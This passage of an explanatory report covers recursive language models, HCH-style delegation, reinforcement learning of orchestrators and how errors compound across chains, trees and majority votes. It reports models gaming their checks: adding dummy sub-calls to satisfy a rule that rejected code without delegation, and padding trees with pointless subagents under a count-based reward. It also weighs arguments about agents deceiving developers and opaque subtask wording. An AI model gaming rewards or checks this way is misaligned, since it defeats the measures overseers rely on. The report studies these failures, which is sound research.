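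| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, with hints | 28.6 | 37.0 | 27.0 | 32.0 | 19.1 | 30.0 |
| RLM | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| RLM, with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Without hints, the RLM improved the overall score but solved only 5.6% of the mathematics problems, against 26.0% for the model alone. Judging by the hints, the root seems to have been trying to solve the problems in code, which probably works much better for chess than for competition mathematics. The hints include a warning that trying to "think harder" in the code session scores about 0%, and an instruction for the root to stop if it is writing Python that solves or simulates anything.

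*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) also reports the same tendency in experiments with the reference RLM code, where the model often solved a task by writing Python instead of delegating parts of it. When the researchers rejected any block of code that didn't call a sub-model, the model added dummy calls and kept solving the task itself. They eventually replaced the session with a restricted workspace where the model could organise text but not compute.

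The LongCoT-mini hints give the root a complete method:

1. Ask a sub-call to list the smaller problems word for word, along with which ones depend on which.
2. Send every problem whose inputs are ready to sub-calls in parallel.
3. Check each answer before using it, for example by asking a second sub-call and accepting the answer only if the two agree.
4. Copy the checked values into the problems that depend on them.
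5. Assemble the final answer from the stored results, with no further calculation.

Researchers wrote this method, and the benchmark's problems were already made of separable parts. The experiment therefore shows that a model can carry out a good division of a problem when someone has described how to find it. Wentworth's objection to HCH was about finding the division in the first place. Even with hints, the RLM scored 32.0 in mathematics, while GPT-5.2 with hints and no code session scored 37.0.

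### A reproduction with deeper recursion

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against deep recursion. This reproduction from March tested two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, on OOLONG and on S-NIAH, where the model must find one phrase hidden in a long unrelated text.

| Model | Task | Alone | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | S-NIAH | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
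| Kimi K2 | S-NIAH | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | OOLONG | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2 | OOLONG | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

The logs show runs failing in several ways. In one run, DeepSeek was asked to find a "magic number" in the text, but answered with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics. Kimi K2 sometimes returned the Python code that would have printed its answer instead of the answer itself. In another run, DeepSeek spent more than 12 minutes on redundant sub-calls that checked labels it already had.

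DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds per S-NIAH question without the scaffold, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. Adding the scaffold raised token use and cost by orders of magnitude, while going from depth 1 to depth 2 mainly added time. DeepSeek's token use on S-NIAH fell from 25,200 at depth 1 to 20,100 at depth 2, which Wang attributes to runs that crashed early or got stuck in loops.

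These results conflict with GPT-5's steady improvement on OOLONG-Pairs, but Wang didn't test that benchmark. On OOLONG, where both studies tested depth, GPT-5 gained half a point between depth 1 and depth 2, while Qwen3-Coder lost 22 points and Wang's two models lost 5 and 8.4. The models' coding ability is a plausible reason for the difference, and their instructions may be another. Zhang and colleagues wrote the original instructions for GPT-5 and had to adapt them for Qwen3-Coder.

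Wang's OOLONG texts were also shorter, at 1,024 to 65,536 tokens, compared with 131,000 in the original table. In the original experiments, the RLM consistently beat GPT-5 alone only on texts longer than about 16,000 tokens. Kimi K2 could already handle Wang's shorter texts well in a single call, so the scaffold mostly gave it more chances to make mistakes.

Some of the differences Wang reports could also be due to chance. Each condition was a single run of 20 questions, so DeepSeek's drop from 42.1 to 33.7 amounts to less than two questions. DeepSeek's score of 0.0 on its own is also misleading because, according to Wang's notes, it had found the answers but explained them at length instead of giving them in the required format. The 42-point gain at depth 1 may therefore be mostly a gain in formatting. The slowdown is more convincing, because chance is unlikely to explain a 95-fold increase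 in time.

Wang recommends developing better stopping rules and training models specifically to work as RLMs. Zhang and colleagues had begun such training with the small model Qwen3-8B.

### How much depth could matter

Depth matters a great deal in theory. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) analyses a model that can open a new context for a subproblem, solve it there and return to the old context with the answer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes this arrangement as a stack of frames, where the running instance reads only the top frame.

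Suppose the size of each context is polynomial in the length of the problem. A model that never calls itself can then solve only problems in P, those a computer can solve in polynomial time. Adding a fixed number of levels of recursion helps, but no more than letting a single model summarise its history and continue. If the depth can grow with the problem, the model can solve everything in EXPTIME (also called EXP), the class that weak HCH reaches.

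Real systems all use a fixed number of levels, such as the three that Claude Code allows by default, so on this analysis they should gain no more from nesting than from good compaction. But the theorem is about what a flawless model without a code session could compute. With a code session, an RLM can store far more in variables than its window holds, even at depth 0. In the experiments, the code session often made a bigger difference than the extra levels did.

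Recent uses of the design have mostly stayed shallow. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* uses a recursion depth of 1, with the same model at the root and in the sub-calls.

### An RLM beside HCH

The two definitions look very similar. Write A(P, F) for the answer the RLM loop gives to a prompt P when its code can call a function F, and L for a plain model call. Using one model throughout, RLMs of depth 1, 2 and 3 are

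R₁(P) = A(P, L), R₂(P) = A(P, R₁), R₃(P) = A(P, R₂).

In both HCH and models that call themselves recursively, a node receives a question as text, can ask questions of nodes like itself, and returns an answer to whoever asked. HCH satisfies M(q) = H(q, M), and its recursion has no depth limit.

Like Kennaway's rule that questions must get smaller, the depth limit ensures that the recursion ends. It would end even if every RLM passed its whole prompt to a child unchanged, because at the limit rlm_query automatically makes a plain call instead. However, the depth limit doesn't cap the number of sub-calls at each node. If Qwen3-Coder made 500 sub-calls at each node, a tree of depth 2 would contain 250,501 instances. Ought's budget of calls would prevent this, whereas Zhang and colleagues leave the risk of runaway sub-calls to future work.

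The nodes in an RLM are less alike than those in HCH. GPT-5's children were all instances of GPT-5-mini, a weaker model, and the bottom level of every RLM consists of plain model calls that cannot make further calls. The Qwen3-Coder runs at depths 2 and 3 were closer to HCH, because children could delegate and every level apparently used the same model. Those runs did better than shallower ones on BrowseComp-Plus and worse on CodeQA and OOLONG. On OOLONG-Pairs, their scores fell between those for depth 0 and depth 1.

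The biggest difference is who writes the questions. Hugh writes each one, and he can word the fourth in light of the answer to the third. In the contract example, the model writes one sentence, and the loop turns it into 190 questions. No instance reads them before the program sends them, so if the sentence omits the instruction about territories, all 190 sub-calls lack it. The program can also combine the replies without any model reading them, as it did with the 8,515 pairs.

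In exchange, the root can work on material too long for it to read. Weak HCH can't even start sorting a list of a million items, but an RLM can split the list with one line of code. The variable that holds the prompt works like one of Christiano's pointers, since the root can pass on all or part of the prompt without reading it.

*Prime Agent* (2026) adds features closer to strong HCH. Its root can start a subagent and keep working while the subagent runs. The subagent has its own history and code session, and the root keeps a handle that it can use to ask the subagent follow-up questions, even after the scaffold has compacted the root's own history.

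## Training models to delegate

Zhang and colleagues prompted existing models to work as RLMs. Some of the failures, such as Qwen3-Coder's thousands of needless sub-calls, occurred because the model had not been trained to delegate. Training can remove such mistakes. Training also affects how far people can trust agents that split tasks, because Christiano's 2023 argument for their safety assumed that people would design how the parts fit together.

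### The 2023 dispute

Christiano was defending the publication of research on what AI agents can do, which some people feared would speed up AI development. As part of that defence, he called agents built on language models "an unusually safe way to build powerful AI systems". He contrasted them with systems that developers train end to end, adjusting the whole system to raise its score on the final result. His argument had four premises:

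- People can understand the parts of an agent and the links between them. Each call does a job that a person could describe, and the calls exchange text that a person could read.
- An agent like AutoGPT pursues its goal through steps that a person who understood the goal would rate highly. Nobody has to turn the goal into a measurable score, which leaves less room for reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend.
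- Better scaffolds let developers reach a given level of ability with a weaker model.
- A simpler model is less likely to learn to deceive its developers, especially if people have designed the links around it.

Christiano thought agents might become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared. He traced the idea to his early 2015 post and to ALBA, a scheme he discussed in 2016. In ALBA, developers train a model on people's feedback, and the model solves harder problems by writing out its reasoning and dividing the task. He didn't urge anyone to speed up work on agents for safety's sake, because better agents would also attract more investment in AI generally.

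A commenter disputed most of this. The commenter said that AutoGPT didn't work, and that a long search had turned up no fair task on which passing sub-problems to separate processes beat a well-written prompt. Another participant suggested Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, whose developers had shown that the parts of its scaffold mattered. The commenter accepted the example but suspected that a company like OpenAI would get further with a lot of reinforcement learning and a little scaffolding.

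The commenter also doubted that people could understand the parts for long. In the commenter's view, training on human ratings had already given models a messy mixture of aims, including flattery, and had pushed them to plan internally by favouring short responses. The commenter expected the next step to be end-to-end reinforcement learning in complicated, game-like environments, and ranked this among the worst ways AI could develop for anyone hoping to audit or align it.

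In reply, Christiano gave a 50% chance that splitting a task among calls that each see only part of the context would obviously help, about as much as letting a model write out its reasoning does. He guessed that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference to performance. He also expected models trained this way to still reason in steps that looked comprehensible, divide tasks into pieces people could understand, and use tools made for people. The commenter expected end-to-end training to make a big difference, and thought models' written reasoning would become a less faithful guide to how they reached their answers.

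### Copying a larger model's runs

The simplest training recipe has a small model imitate a larger one that already delegates. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B, which has about a sixtieth as many parameters as Qwen3-Coder:

1. They ran Qwen3-Coder as an RLM on 750 tasks from LongBench Pro, a benchmark of long documents, and collected 2,250 runs. Qwen3-8B made the sub-calls.
2. They dropped the runs that scored zero or ended after one turn, which left 1,072.
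3. They turned each of the root's turns into a separate training example, with the history so far as the input and the root's next message as the output. They discarded turns too long for Qwen3-8B to read.
4. A program repaired common formatting mistakes. In 16% of turns the root had misused the command for giving a written answer, and in 13% it had misused the command for returning a variable.
5. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the examples, which took 48 hours of computing time on Nvidia's H100 chips.

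The trained model, RLM-Qwen3-8B, beat the original model in the same scaffold by a median of 28.3% across the four long-context tasks, none of which it had trained on. It also ran more than three times as fast. The 28.3% gain is relative to the original model, which had struggled as an RLM, so it doesn't imply high scores.

The researchers took training examples only from the root because they reasoned that sub-calls are ordinary requests, which a general-purpose model can already handle. They thought the hard part was learning to work with text stored in variables and to recognise when a sub-call would help. Iterated amplification also trains one model to imitate a more capable system, but it teaches the new model to answer without the tree of calls, whereas RLM-Qwen3-8B learned to build one.

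In a smaller experiment, the same team used reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B, with rewards for answers that a program could check. The task was to find and reproduce particular passages in a long text. The model practised on texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens with two target passages, and its score also improved on texts of 512,000 to 1 million tokens with eight.

### Kimi K2.5 and its frozen subagents

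A model trained to imitate runs can't learn ways of dividing tasks that don't appear in them. Reinforcement learning lets it try different divisions and keep the ones that work. Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning to train the model described in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), whose orchestrator divides a task into different kinds of sub-problems and runs them in parallel. Moonshot reports that the orchestrator can direct up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps without predefined roles.

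Moonshot trained only the orchestrator. The subagents ran on an earlier, fixed version of the model, and the training process treated their work as something the orchestrator reads, like a web page or a program's output. The Prompt Engineering Guide gives two reasons for this approach. A correct final answer doesn't show that every subagent did its part well, so it's unclear which ones deserve credit. Rewards in multi-agent systems are also rare and noisy, which makes training unstable.

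Moonshot rewarded Kimi K2.5 for starting subagents as well as for solving problems, according to *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. In one example, a user asked for the top three YouTube channels in each of 100 fields. The orchestrator researched the fields, then started 100 subagents to search YouTube and put their findings in a spreadsheet.

A model rewarded for starting subagents could learn to start them just to earn the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a countermeasure called "critical steps", which penalises runs that only look parallel. The survey treats K2.5 as the best-documented commercial example of a trained orchestrator, but Moonshot hasn't published enough for others to repeat the training.

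It is also unclear how much the training achieved. In the SwarmBench tests by Gao and colleagues, K2.5 averaged 32.8 as an orchestrator, well below GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But these scores also reflect the models' underlying capability, and the benchmark did not include a version of K2.5 without the orchestration training.

### Recursive Agent Optimization

In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that runs every node in the tree, using the work of all the nodes to update it. The scaffold resembles an RLM's, but a parent can run several children at the same time.

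Each node gets its own reward. Write s(X) for how well a node succeeded at its task X, from 0 to 1, and C(X) for the set of its children. The reward is

R(X) = s(X) + λ × (average of s(c) over the children c in C(X)),

with the second term equal to zero if the node has no children. The number λ, which is zero or more, controls the size of the bonus for delegating well. Suppose λ is 0.4, the node solves its own task, and two of its three children solve theirs. The reward is

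1 + 0.4 × 2/3 ≈ 1.27.

The same rule applies to every node, so a child that solves its subtask gets credit even if its parent fails. This helps early in training, when the root rarely succeeds and its result alone would give the model little to learn from.

Training runs each task eight times, producing eight trees. It then subtracts the average root reward of the other seven trees from each node's reward. If those roots averaged 0.47, the node in the example scored 0.80 above this baseline, so training makes its actions more likely.

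In a tree with one root, 10 children and 100 grandchildren, the grandchildren make up 90% of the nodes and would dominate the update if every node counted equally. Gandhi and colleagues therefore weight each node by N / ((D + 1) × N_d), where N is the total number of nodes, D is the depth of the tree and N_d is the number of nodes at that level. With 111 nodes on three levels, the weights are 37 for the root, 3.7 for each child and 0.37 for each grandchild, so each level contributes 37 in total.

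To test these choices, the researchers trained four versions on a crafting game for 100 steps. The full method solved 89% of the test tasks, compared with 75% without the weights, 79% when every subagent received the root's reward instead of its own, and 61% with both changes.

### Rewarding the number of successful children

The bonus uses the children's success rate because rewarding the number of successful children led the model to start many subagents on easy, unnecessary subtasks. When Gandhi and colleagues tried this with λ still at 0.4, the number of subagents and the time per training step grew uncontrollably, and the success rate collapsed after step 40 of 50.

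The arithmetic explains why:

| What the node does | Reward with success rate | Reward with success count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solves its task alone | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Solves it, and 2 of 3 children succeed | 1.27 | 1.8 |
| Solves it, and all 20 trivial subtasks succeed | 1.40 | 9.0 |
| Fails, but all 20 trivial subtasks succeed | 0.40 | 8.0 |

Under the count, a node that fails its own task but delegates 20 trivial jobs earns eight times as much reward as a node that completes its task without delegating. Each extra job adds 0.4, so the reward gives the model no incentive to stop delegating.

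The success rate caps the bonus at 0.4, but a node can still gain by delegating needlessly. A node that solves its task and delegates one trivial job earns 1.40, while one that solves the task alone earns 1.00. The researchers found that training with this bonus stayed stable. When the untrained model already delegated enough, they removed the bonus by setting λ to zero.

### Crafting, transcripts and web research

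The crafting game, TextCraft-Synth, uses invented recipes in which an ingredient may itself need several crafting steps. Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only on medium tasks, whose recipes are four to six levels deep, then tested it on easier tasks and on hard ones, whose recipes are seven to nine levels deep. The single agents in the table are versions of the same model trained with reinforcement learning to work alone. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

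| Difficulty | Single, 8K window | Recursive, 8K window | Single, 256K window | Recursive, 256K window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 55 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Medium | 17 | 96 | 87 | 98 |
| Hard | 0 | 88 | 20 | 88 |

Every task fit in the large window, so limited space alone doesn't explain the gap between 88% and 20% on hard tasks. Extra attempts don't close the gap either. When the single agent had 25 attempts and needed only one success, it solved 48% of the hard tasks and used about twice as many steps as the recursive agent.

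On hard tasks that both agents solved, the recursive agent took more steps but finished in 73 seconds, compared with 180 for the single agent, because it ran most of its subagents in parallel. It also processed 1.2 million tokens, while the single agent processed 8.6 million, nearly all of them from rereading its own history.

Crafting suits recursion unusually well. The game provides each item's recipe, so the agent never has to work out how to divide the task, the step Wentworth expected people in HCH to find hard. The recursive agent's instructions also strongly recommended delegating intermediate items.

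DeepDive, a set of web research questions, is a more realistic test. For one question, the agent has to find a Southeast Asian state, then its last ruler, then a legend linked to him, then the year of a film about that legend. The question identifies the ruler only through an adviser who forgave him. Recursive training raised the success rate from 0.24 to 0.40. On questions that both agents solved, the recursive agent took about 18 times as long and used 28 times as many tokens. Only 1.6% of its delegations ran in parallel, compared with 84% in the crafting game, because each search depended on the previous one.

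The recursive agent answered 20 of the 50 questions correctly and the single agent answered 12, too small a difference to rule out chance. The recursive agent also used many more tokens, so a fairer comparison would let the single agent try each question many times. The researchers made that comparison on the other two benchmarks but not on DeepDive.

They also tested a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, on OOLONG-Real, a part of the OOLONG benchmark made from transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games. This was the only one of the three main experiments to include the delegation bonus, with λ = 0.4. The recursive agent averaged 0.320, against 0.203 for the single agent, which had learned to rely on fast but inaccurate keyword searches. For a while during training, the recursive agent filled the root's window by printing the whole transcript into it, then went back to giving chunks to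 subagents. Nearly all its successful runs used a single layer of subagents.

Gandhi and colleagues present the work as evidence that recursion can help beyond depth 1, in contrast to Wang's reproduction. Some of the crafting runs went up to ten levels deep, but none of the comparisons includes an agent trained with a maximum depth of 1, so it's hard to tell how much the extra levels contributed. On a simpler task, finding one relevant email in an inbox, the recursive agent learned faster at first, but the single agent caught up.

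### Learning from isolated contexts

The gap on hard crafting tasks raises the question of why splitting the context should help a model with problems harder than any it has trained on. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (September 2026) offers an explanation based on what a model can see during training. Its experiments use a small six-layer network that evaluates expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result.

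The researchers trained two versions of a model on the same computations. The full-trace version reads everything written so far, as a model does when it reasons in one long text. The isolated version reads only the sub-problem it is solving. On new problems like those in training, both were almost perfect after training on enough examples. The researchers also prove that a full-trace model can imitate an isolated one with little overhead, so isolation offers at most a modest advantage on such problems.

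The two versions performed differently on longer problems. The longest training traces had 595 tokens, and the table shows the percentage of correct answers on problems with longer traces.

| Length of trace, compared with the longest in training | Isolated | Full trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3 | 79.0 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 98.6 | 10.6 |
| More than 5 times | 76.4 | 9.7 |

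The full-trace version had learned shortcuts. In one experiment, a value from deep inside the computation always equalled the final answer during training. When the two differed in testing, the full-trace version still gave that value 92.7% of the time and the right answer 7.0% of the time. The isolated version had no access to the value and was right 87.3% of the time.

The theory assumes that a learner picks the shortest rule that fits its examples, and "copy that value" is a shorter rule than "do the arithmetic". Under this assumption, whenever the full-trace learner finds a rule shorter than any rule that uses the sub-problem alone, it will provably get some sub-problem from training wrong once the surrounding text changes. The isolated version avoids this because its input excludes the surrounding text. But the guarantee covers only sub-problems that appeared in training. The isolated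 version's accuracy fell on the longest traces, where some sub-problems were longer than any in training.

These results are consistent with the crafting results, but they come from a tiny network on synthetic arithmetic, not from language-model agents. The proof also assumes that the right answer to a sub-problem depends only on how the sub-problem is described. This holds for arithmetic and crafting recipes, but not for finding conflicts between contracts.

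### Measured success in place of an assisted person

Iterated amplification trains a model to give the answer a person would give with help from the model's current version, whereas the systems described here are trained on other targets.

| Method | What learns | What it learns from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitative amplification | A new model that replaces the tree | Answers from a person helped by the current model |
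| RLM-Qwen3-8B | The root | A larger model's turns as the root |
| Kimi K2.5 | The orchestrator | Correct answers, plus a reward for starting subagents |
| Recursive Agent Optimization | Every node | Its own measured success and, in some runs, its children's |

In both K2.5's training and amplification, an earlier version of the model answers the sub-questions while the new version learns. In amplification, a person chooses the sub-questions, whereas K2.5's orchestrator learns to divide a task in whatever way earns the most reward.

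Recursive Agent Optimization depends heavily on how well success can be measured. In the crafting game, a program can check whether an agent made the right item. On DeepDive and OOLONG-Real, no program can check a subagent's work, so Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge it. Where no such judge is available, they suggest scoring every agent by the root's success, but this brings back the credit problem that led Moonshot to freeze its subagents.

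The model also writes the subtasks it is judged on. Under the count bonus, pointless subtasks were the easiest way to earn reward, whereas a person in amplification gains nothing by asking a pointless question. Even without a bonus, the reward does not require subtasks that a person would have chosen or could understand. Because parent and child run on the same model, training could in principle favour wording that only that model can interpret. The judge, GPT-5-mini, may limit this because it has to interpret a goal well enough to decide whether the subagent met it.

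### How the 2023 predictions have fared

The commenter was right that developers would turn to end-to-end reinforcement learning. Christiano's guess that it would make at most a marginal difference looks wrong, at least for small models. Qwen3-4B could solve at least a few crafting tasks by delegating before training, and its success rate on these tasks was 96% afterwards. A frontier model might gain less, because it starts out better at delegating.

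Christiano gave a 50% chance that splitting the context would obviously help, and on some tasks it has. Adding sub-calls to GPT-5 with a code session raised its score on OOLONG-Pairs from 43.9 to 58.0, and recursive agents beat single agents by a much wider margin on hard crafting tasks. But splitting brought no lasting benefit in email search, and in MS-Eval delegation was followed by a worse result more often than a better one. The gains contradict the commenter's claim that splitting never beats a good prompt on a fair task.

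Some evidence supports the hope that splitting tasks would let weaker models do more. The 30-billion-parameter model scored 0.320 on OOLONG-Real, close to much larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, which both scored 0.37. But Christiano saw the advantage of weaker models as reducing developers' reliance on end-to-end optimisation, which is how this model achieved its score.

He predicted only that the reasoning steps would be superficially comprehensible, and so far they have been. The trained agents still write ordinary Python, search the web with tools a person could use, and give their subagents goals in words or short lists. Some of this is due to the scaffold, since in the crafting game a goal has to be a list of items and quantities. None of these experiments tested whether the agents' written reasoning reflects how they choose their actions, which the commenter doubted.

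Christiano's prediction about reward hacking fared worst. Within 50 training steps, a model with 4 billion parameters, nowhere near human-level usefulness, learned to pad its tree with pointless subagents. Christiano might reply that this wasn't serious, since the researchers spotted it and changed the formula. His reasoning holds up better than his forecast. He expected little reward hacking because agents like AutoGPT had no measurable goal to exploit, and the padding appeared in a system that had been given a measurable goal.

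## How errors build up in chains and trees

A model that delegates well still makes mistakes, and a long task gives it many chances to make one. Suppose a task has 100 steps, all of them necessary, and a model gets each step right 99% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, meaning that one mistake doesn't make another more or less likely, the whole task succeeds with probability

0.99^100 = 36.6%.

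The table gives p^n, the probability that n necessary steps all succeed when each succeeds with probability p.

| Steps | 99% per step | 99.9% per step | 99.99% per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36.8% | 90.5% |

Errors also build up when the work is arranged as a tree. If a task needs 100 leaves (instances at the bottom of the tree) and each is right 99% of the time, all 100 are right 36.6% of the time. The tree may do worse, because the instances above the leaves can also fail. With ten children per node, 11 instances each have to divide a task and join the results. If each of those 22 operations also succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that the whole tree succeeds falls to 0.99^122, or 29.3%.

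A tree can still help by making each step more accurate, because each leaf reads less text. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) reports that a model's own errors can grow faster than linearly with the length of its input. If they grew with the square of the length, splitting a text into ten equal parts would reduce the errors in each part to a hundredth of the original number, and the total across all ten parts to a tenth.

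A tree can also limit the damage from a mistake. In a 100-step chain, an error at step 3 can spoil the 97 steps after it. In the search for contracts that expire before the end of 2027, a subagent that misreads a date spoils one row out of 200. If the leaves are 99% accurate, about two rows would be wrong, and the company might still find the list useful.

### What a vote adds

One way to check a step is to run it three times and accept the answer that at least two runs give. The step then fails only if two or three runs are wrong, which happens with probability

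3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0298%.

Each step is now right 99.97% of the time and all 100 steps 97.1% of the time, for three times as many calls.

This assumes that the three runs make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that the copies share half of their errors. On 0.5% of steps, all copies give the same wrong answer, so adding copies cannot raise the success rate above 0.995^100, or 60.6%. Three copies already reach 60.1%.

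| Share of errors common to all copies | Success with three copies | Ceiling with any number of copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97.1% | 100% |
| 10% | 88.3% | 90.5% |
| 50% | 60.1% | 60.6% |
| All | 36.6% | 36.6% |

Voting also helps only if the votes are counted reliably. Schulman (2003) describes a limit that John von Neumann noted for circuits that take a majority of three inputs. If the part that takes the majority fails at least one time in six, its output is wrong more often than its inputs are. Much smaller failure rates also matter. If three workers are each wrong 1% of the time, and a model that compares their answers reverses the verdict 1% of the time, the step fails 1.03% of the time, which is slightly worse than using one worker and no vote.

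### How often copies share a mistake

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) describes independence as the only "truly restrictive" assumption of the two commonly made in the theory of voting. Language models often violate it. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared the answers of 37 models to more than 12,000 multiple-choice problems. All 37 missed 160 of the problems, each of which had nine wrong options. If the models had chosen among the wrong options at random, the most popular one would have attracted about 23% of them. On one problem all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did.

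*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree with each other more often when they are wrong. Voting among stronger models can therefore miss a larger share of their mistakes, even though they make fewer.

The benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) shows the effect on an actual vote. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, even though at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of them. The best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models can't fully explain the result, because 15 independent models that were each right only 75% of the time would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time.

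These tests compare different models on questions of knowledge. Copies of one model would presumably share at least as many false beliefs, since they have the same training. But if one copy makes a random slip while following a clear rule, another copy will probably not make the same slip.

### Unequal steps and repaired mistakes

The basic formula also treats all steps as equally hard, which gives the highest chance of success for a given average accuracy. Suppose 99 steps are right 99.9% of the time and one is right half the time. The average is 99.4%, and a chain of 100 equal steps with that accuracy would succeed 54.8% of the time, but the uneven chain succeeds only 45.3% of the time. When there is a single wrong alternative, majority voting doesn't improve a step that is right half the time, and it makes a less accurate step worse. If a step is right 40% of the time, a majority of three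 is right 35.2% of the time.

A coding agent that runs its tests can notice a mistake and try again, which raises its chance of success. If it repaired nine mistakes out of ten, the 100-step task would succeed 90.5% of the time instead of 36.6%. Some tasks also tolerate a few errors. If the task could absorb two mistakes, it would succeed 92.1% of the time without any checks. The 36.6% figure is therefore a much better estimate for a calculation in which every line matters than for a research report.

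### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that used voting to complete a task of more than a million steps without an error. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with D disks takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, so the minimum for 20 disks is 1,048,575. In earlier research, leading models working alone usually managed five or six disks, but their success rate dropped to zero with more.

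MAKER uses a separate model call for every vote on every move:

1. The program gives GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current positions of the disks. The model returns one move and the new positions.
2. The program discards the reply if it is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format.
3. It collects more replies until one answer has three more votes than any other. Only exact matches count as the same answer.
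4. It passes the winning positions to the next step.

Write p for the accuracy of one call and k for the required lead. If the right answer competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

This formula gives the following chances of completing all 1,048,575 moves.

| Accuracy of one call | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 0% | 34% | 98.9% |
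| 99.9% | 35% | 99.9% | More than 99.99% |

The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. With a lead of three, the run needed at least 3.1 million calls, but an ordinary program could make the calls for each move in parallel.

Small steps keep the cost down. If each call made m moves, two replies would support each other only if they matched on all m, so the expected cost includes a factor of 1/p^(m−1), where p is the accuracy per move. At 99% accuracy, this factor is 1 for single moves, 2.7 for blocks of 100 and about 23,000 for blocks of 1,000.

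The puzzle suits the method for several reasons. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so no call had to work out how to solve the puzzle or divide it. Everything a call needed fit in a short text. Each move had one right answer, so a program could count the votes by exact comparison. The error rate stayed stable as the researchers added disks. Because they knew every right answer in advance, they could measure p on a sample of moves, then choose the model and the lead before paying for the full run. They acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle, and they present the result as a test of whether models can execute a given plan.

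The errors were mostly independent. In two runs of GPT-4.1-mini on the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. In the full experiment, though, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than the one or two expected if errors were independent. Long or badly formatted replies accounted for many of these cases, which is why the program discards such replies.

Move 10,241 needed 18 votes before the right answer won. In two sample replies, the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and mistook disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk. In both, it then moved disk 13 to that peg, but it wrote the disk at opposite ends of the list. The exact-match rule counted these as different answers, which split the votes for the same mistake.

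### What the scaling study measured

Few office tasks come with a fixed strategy and one correct answer per step. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested agents on six benchmarks of more ordinary work, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same tools, prompts and total budget.

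The last column of the table divides each design's average failure rate by the single agent's.

| Design | How the agents work together | Average success | Trace-level error growth | Failed tasks against one agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | One loop | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | Each works alone, then the system strings their outputs together | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
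| Decentralised | Agents debate in rounds | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator directs the others and compares their work | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator, plus some messages between the others | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The figure of 17.2 comes from a trace-level measure, which uses the tokens in each run's records to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. Independent teams can't have failed 17 times as many tasks, because the single agents already failed more than half. Kim and colleagues estimate that teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents, and their average success rates imply even lower ratios for three of the four teams.

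The trace-level measure also had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.658) in their statistical model of success once they included the other measures of coordination. They conclude that efficiency and the extra messages explain the differences between designs better than the spread of errors does. The study therefore supports the modest claim that teams with a check do better than teams without one, but it gives little reason to think that an orchestrator cuts failures to a quarter.

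The independent teams also didn't vote. The system joined their outputs without comparing them, so adding agents didn't add a check. In the teams with an orchestrator or a debate, factual errors fell by 22.7% on average, and by 31.4% on financial analysis, where the agents could compare numbers. If a check removed 22.7% of the errors in the 100-step chain, its success rate would rise from 36.6% to 46.0%. An ideal majority vote of three would remove 97% of the errors.

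Checks worked better on some types of error than others. The rates for each type are below, with gaps where Kim and colleagues give no separate figure.

| Type of error | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
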